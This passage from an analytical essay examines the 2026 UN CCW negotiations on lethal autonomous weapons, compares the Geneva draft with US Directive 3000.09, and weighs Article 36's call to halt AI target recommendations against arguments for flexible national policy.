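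That may be why accounts of the final bargaining rely on leaks. The Washington Post had three sources familiar with the talks and had seen documents, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). It reported that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text during the last 15 hours. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) relays the Post's claim that they deleted a requirement for AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. They also forced out a requirement that humans review the targets AI selects, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

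The first deletion is easy to believe, because the ICRC's August paper describes that requirement in the July draft. The second is harder to match with the earlier texts. The December draft has a human assess legal obligations, including the effects of selecting targets, but it contains no duty to review each target, and Human Rights Watch didn't mention one on the second day. If the diplomats removed only the general assessment, the text lost less than the press reports suggest, because a commander can assess the likely effects of a truck-hunting munition without seeing the trucks.

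The United States reportedly objected to the phrase "predictable and reliable", although its own directive already requires reliability testing. The chair acknowledged that some delegations thought the paragraph used terms with no agreed meaning in the law of war, which may explain the objection. A government may be willing to apply such a term to its own weapons but not want foreign lawyers to interpret it.

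On 4 September the group adopted its report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report didn't fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. More than 70 states had already backed the draft elements as a basis for negotiations.

### The Review Conference in November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 into the early hours of the 21st, had to decide whether to negotiate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

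The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough and raised procedural objections. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the majority gave way during the last night. A "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

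The expert group therefore has two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who clearly wants a treaty, concludes that states serious about one will have to pursue it elsewhere.

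Switzerland is right that the consensus rule made a treaty mandate impossible without Russia's agreement. But the same rule will apply in 2028, and the mandate no longer mentions the restrictions on targets, area and time that would make an instrument useful to someone in the valley.

### Both texts and the six steps

The December draft is more detailed than what states later agreed to, so comparing it with the directive shows roughly how far the Geneva approach could have gone.

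| Step | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva draft of December 2025 | Left open for the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Covers an autonomous weapon's own search, but not unarmed drones | Limit the types of target | Who may put the truck on a watch list |
| Fix | Realistic testing of the weapon | A human assesses the effects of the identification function | Whether anyone must look at this truck |
| Track | The weapon must work as anticipated | No significant change to the mission without a human | Whether it is still the same truck |
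| Target | Appropriate judgement and care by the commander | Limit duration, area and number of engagements | How much checking is enough |
| Engage | Break off or ask if the attack can't stay within the intended time and area | Deactivation, self-destruction or both | What happens when the school bus arrives |
| Assess | New review if the weapon or its use changes substantially | Investigate and report possible violations | Whether anyone checks a sample of ordinary strikes |

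Both texts set their strongest rules for the target and engage steps of an autonomous weapon and their weakest for the search and identification that come first. Neither would have required anything of the people who kept Minab's outdated record. The Geneva draft asks states to reduce automation bias, but only in autonomous weapons, though the danger is at least as great when an officer approves a target list.

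The report that the group adopted in September might cover more equipment than earlier drafts did. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so the station wasn't part of the weapon under the old wording. Under the new wording, sensors and analytical software might count simply because they can contribute to a strike, and they might then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same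 thing. Sari doubts this, and isn't sure that anyone intended the wider result.

Even under the wider reading, a system probably doesn't count as an autonomous weapon if a person approves the strike. If software finds the flatbed, labels it a launcher and passes it to a drone that attacks, the whole chain could be an autonomous weapon. But if an officer presses "approve" after 20 seconds, a human has intervened, and the same software falls outside the definition. An army could therefore avoid the rules by adding a person who checks almost nothing.

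The Political Declaration, which no state has to follow, is the exception because it covers military AI in general and not just weapons. It asks states to train the people who use these systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This request would apply to Lavender or Maven as well as to drones.

### The call to halt target recommendations

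Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons and takes its name from the Protocol's article on legal reviews, wants to close this gap. In March 2026 it called on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* argues that such systems risk attacks based on biased data, encourage surveillance and treat people "as objects to be processed". It says future rules should prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. It also says people should have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems, and states should disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results.

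The organisation acknowledges that defenders of the technology expect it to protect civilians, but argues that imagined benefits shouldn't outweigh the harm seen in real wars, where the pattern has been more attacks with little human evaluation. Evidence from Gaza gives this argument some support, although the Israeli military disputes much of that evidence. The evidence from Minab is weaker because nobody has shown that software caused the mistake there.

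A halt would have stopped the use of Lavender that Abraham's sources describe. It would also stop some fairly harmless uses, such as a program that searches hours of video for long vehicles near launch sites and leaves the rest to analysts. The ICRC's strict reading of the law would allow such a program. States could instead stop programs that add names or buildings to a target list but permit software that only removes targets or raises doubts about them, such as a program that compares target files with recent satellite images and flags a possible school. That line would be easier to draw than the one between a recommendation and a decision.

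A right to withhold personal data would be much harder to apply in war. An army won't ask its enemy's soldiers for permission to analyse their phone calls, and it can't give civilians that right without first working out who they are. Companies that hold the data could perhaps refuse to hand it over, as Article 36 asks them to.

### Flexible policy or fixed limits

The best argument for a flexible standard is that the same limit can be too strict in one place and too lax in another. A munition looking for warships across a thousand square kilometres of empty sea may endanger fewer civilians than one searching a village street. Fixed limits can also become outdated. If software becomes better than people at telling launchers from farm trucks, a ban on autonomous attacks on trucks could leave the task to crews who make more mistakes. West thinks the law can be followed with AI at least as well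 as with other modern technology, and wants armies to concentrate on predictability, training and discipline. Hammerton thinks autonomous weapons might reduce unlawful killing and proposes a proper analysis of risks and benefits instead of a ban.

National policy also applies to an army that has the weapons. A treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined it, and Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate".

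But a flexible standard depends on who applies it. In the American system, the department that wants the weapon decides how much judgement is appropriate, and it can waive its own review or rewrite the directive. Another army could adopt the same wording and require much less judgement. Russia's commanders could claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgement when they chose a gas station and a time of day, and no one could prove them wrong from the phrase alone.

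Fixed limits are easier to apply under pressure. A legal adviser can ask whether the target is a radar or a truck, how large the search area is and when the weapon will shut down, and get answers in a minute without understanding the software. Rules that apply to everyone also reduce the fear that an army that checks its targets will lose to one that doesn't. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that existing law governs human decisions and fits poorly with learning systems that respond to many features of their surroundings.

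A state could cheat on such limits, because investigators may not be able to tell from the outside whether a drone chose its own target, as the wrecks in Zaporizhzhia showed. Binding law already forbids attacks on civilian gas stations, and an attacker who ignores that rule is unlikely to respect a limit on search areas. Such a limit might still restrain armies that want to obey the law but are tempted to read it generously.

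People debating these rules tend to merge two choices, whether a rule should be fixed or flexible and whether it should be national or international. A government can set fixed limits in its own policy without waiting for an agreement in Geneva. The American directive already contains one, since a supervised gun that defends a base is exempt from senior review only if it fires at objects and not at people. The Pentagon could also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, unless senior officials had approved a wider use for a particular area and period. The munition over the valley would still be allowed, but senior officials would have to approve its use there during the harvest.
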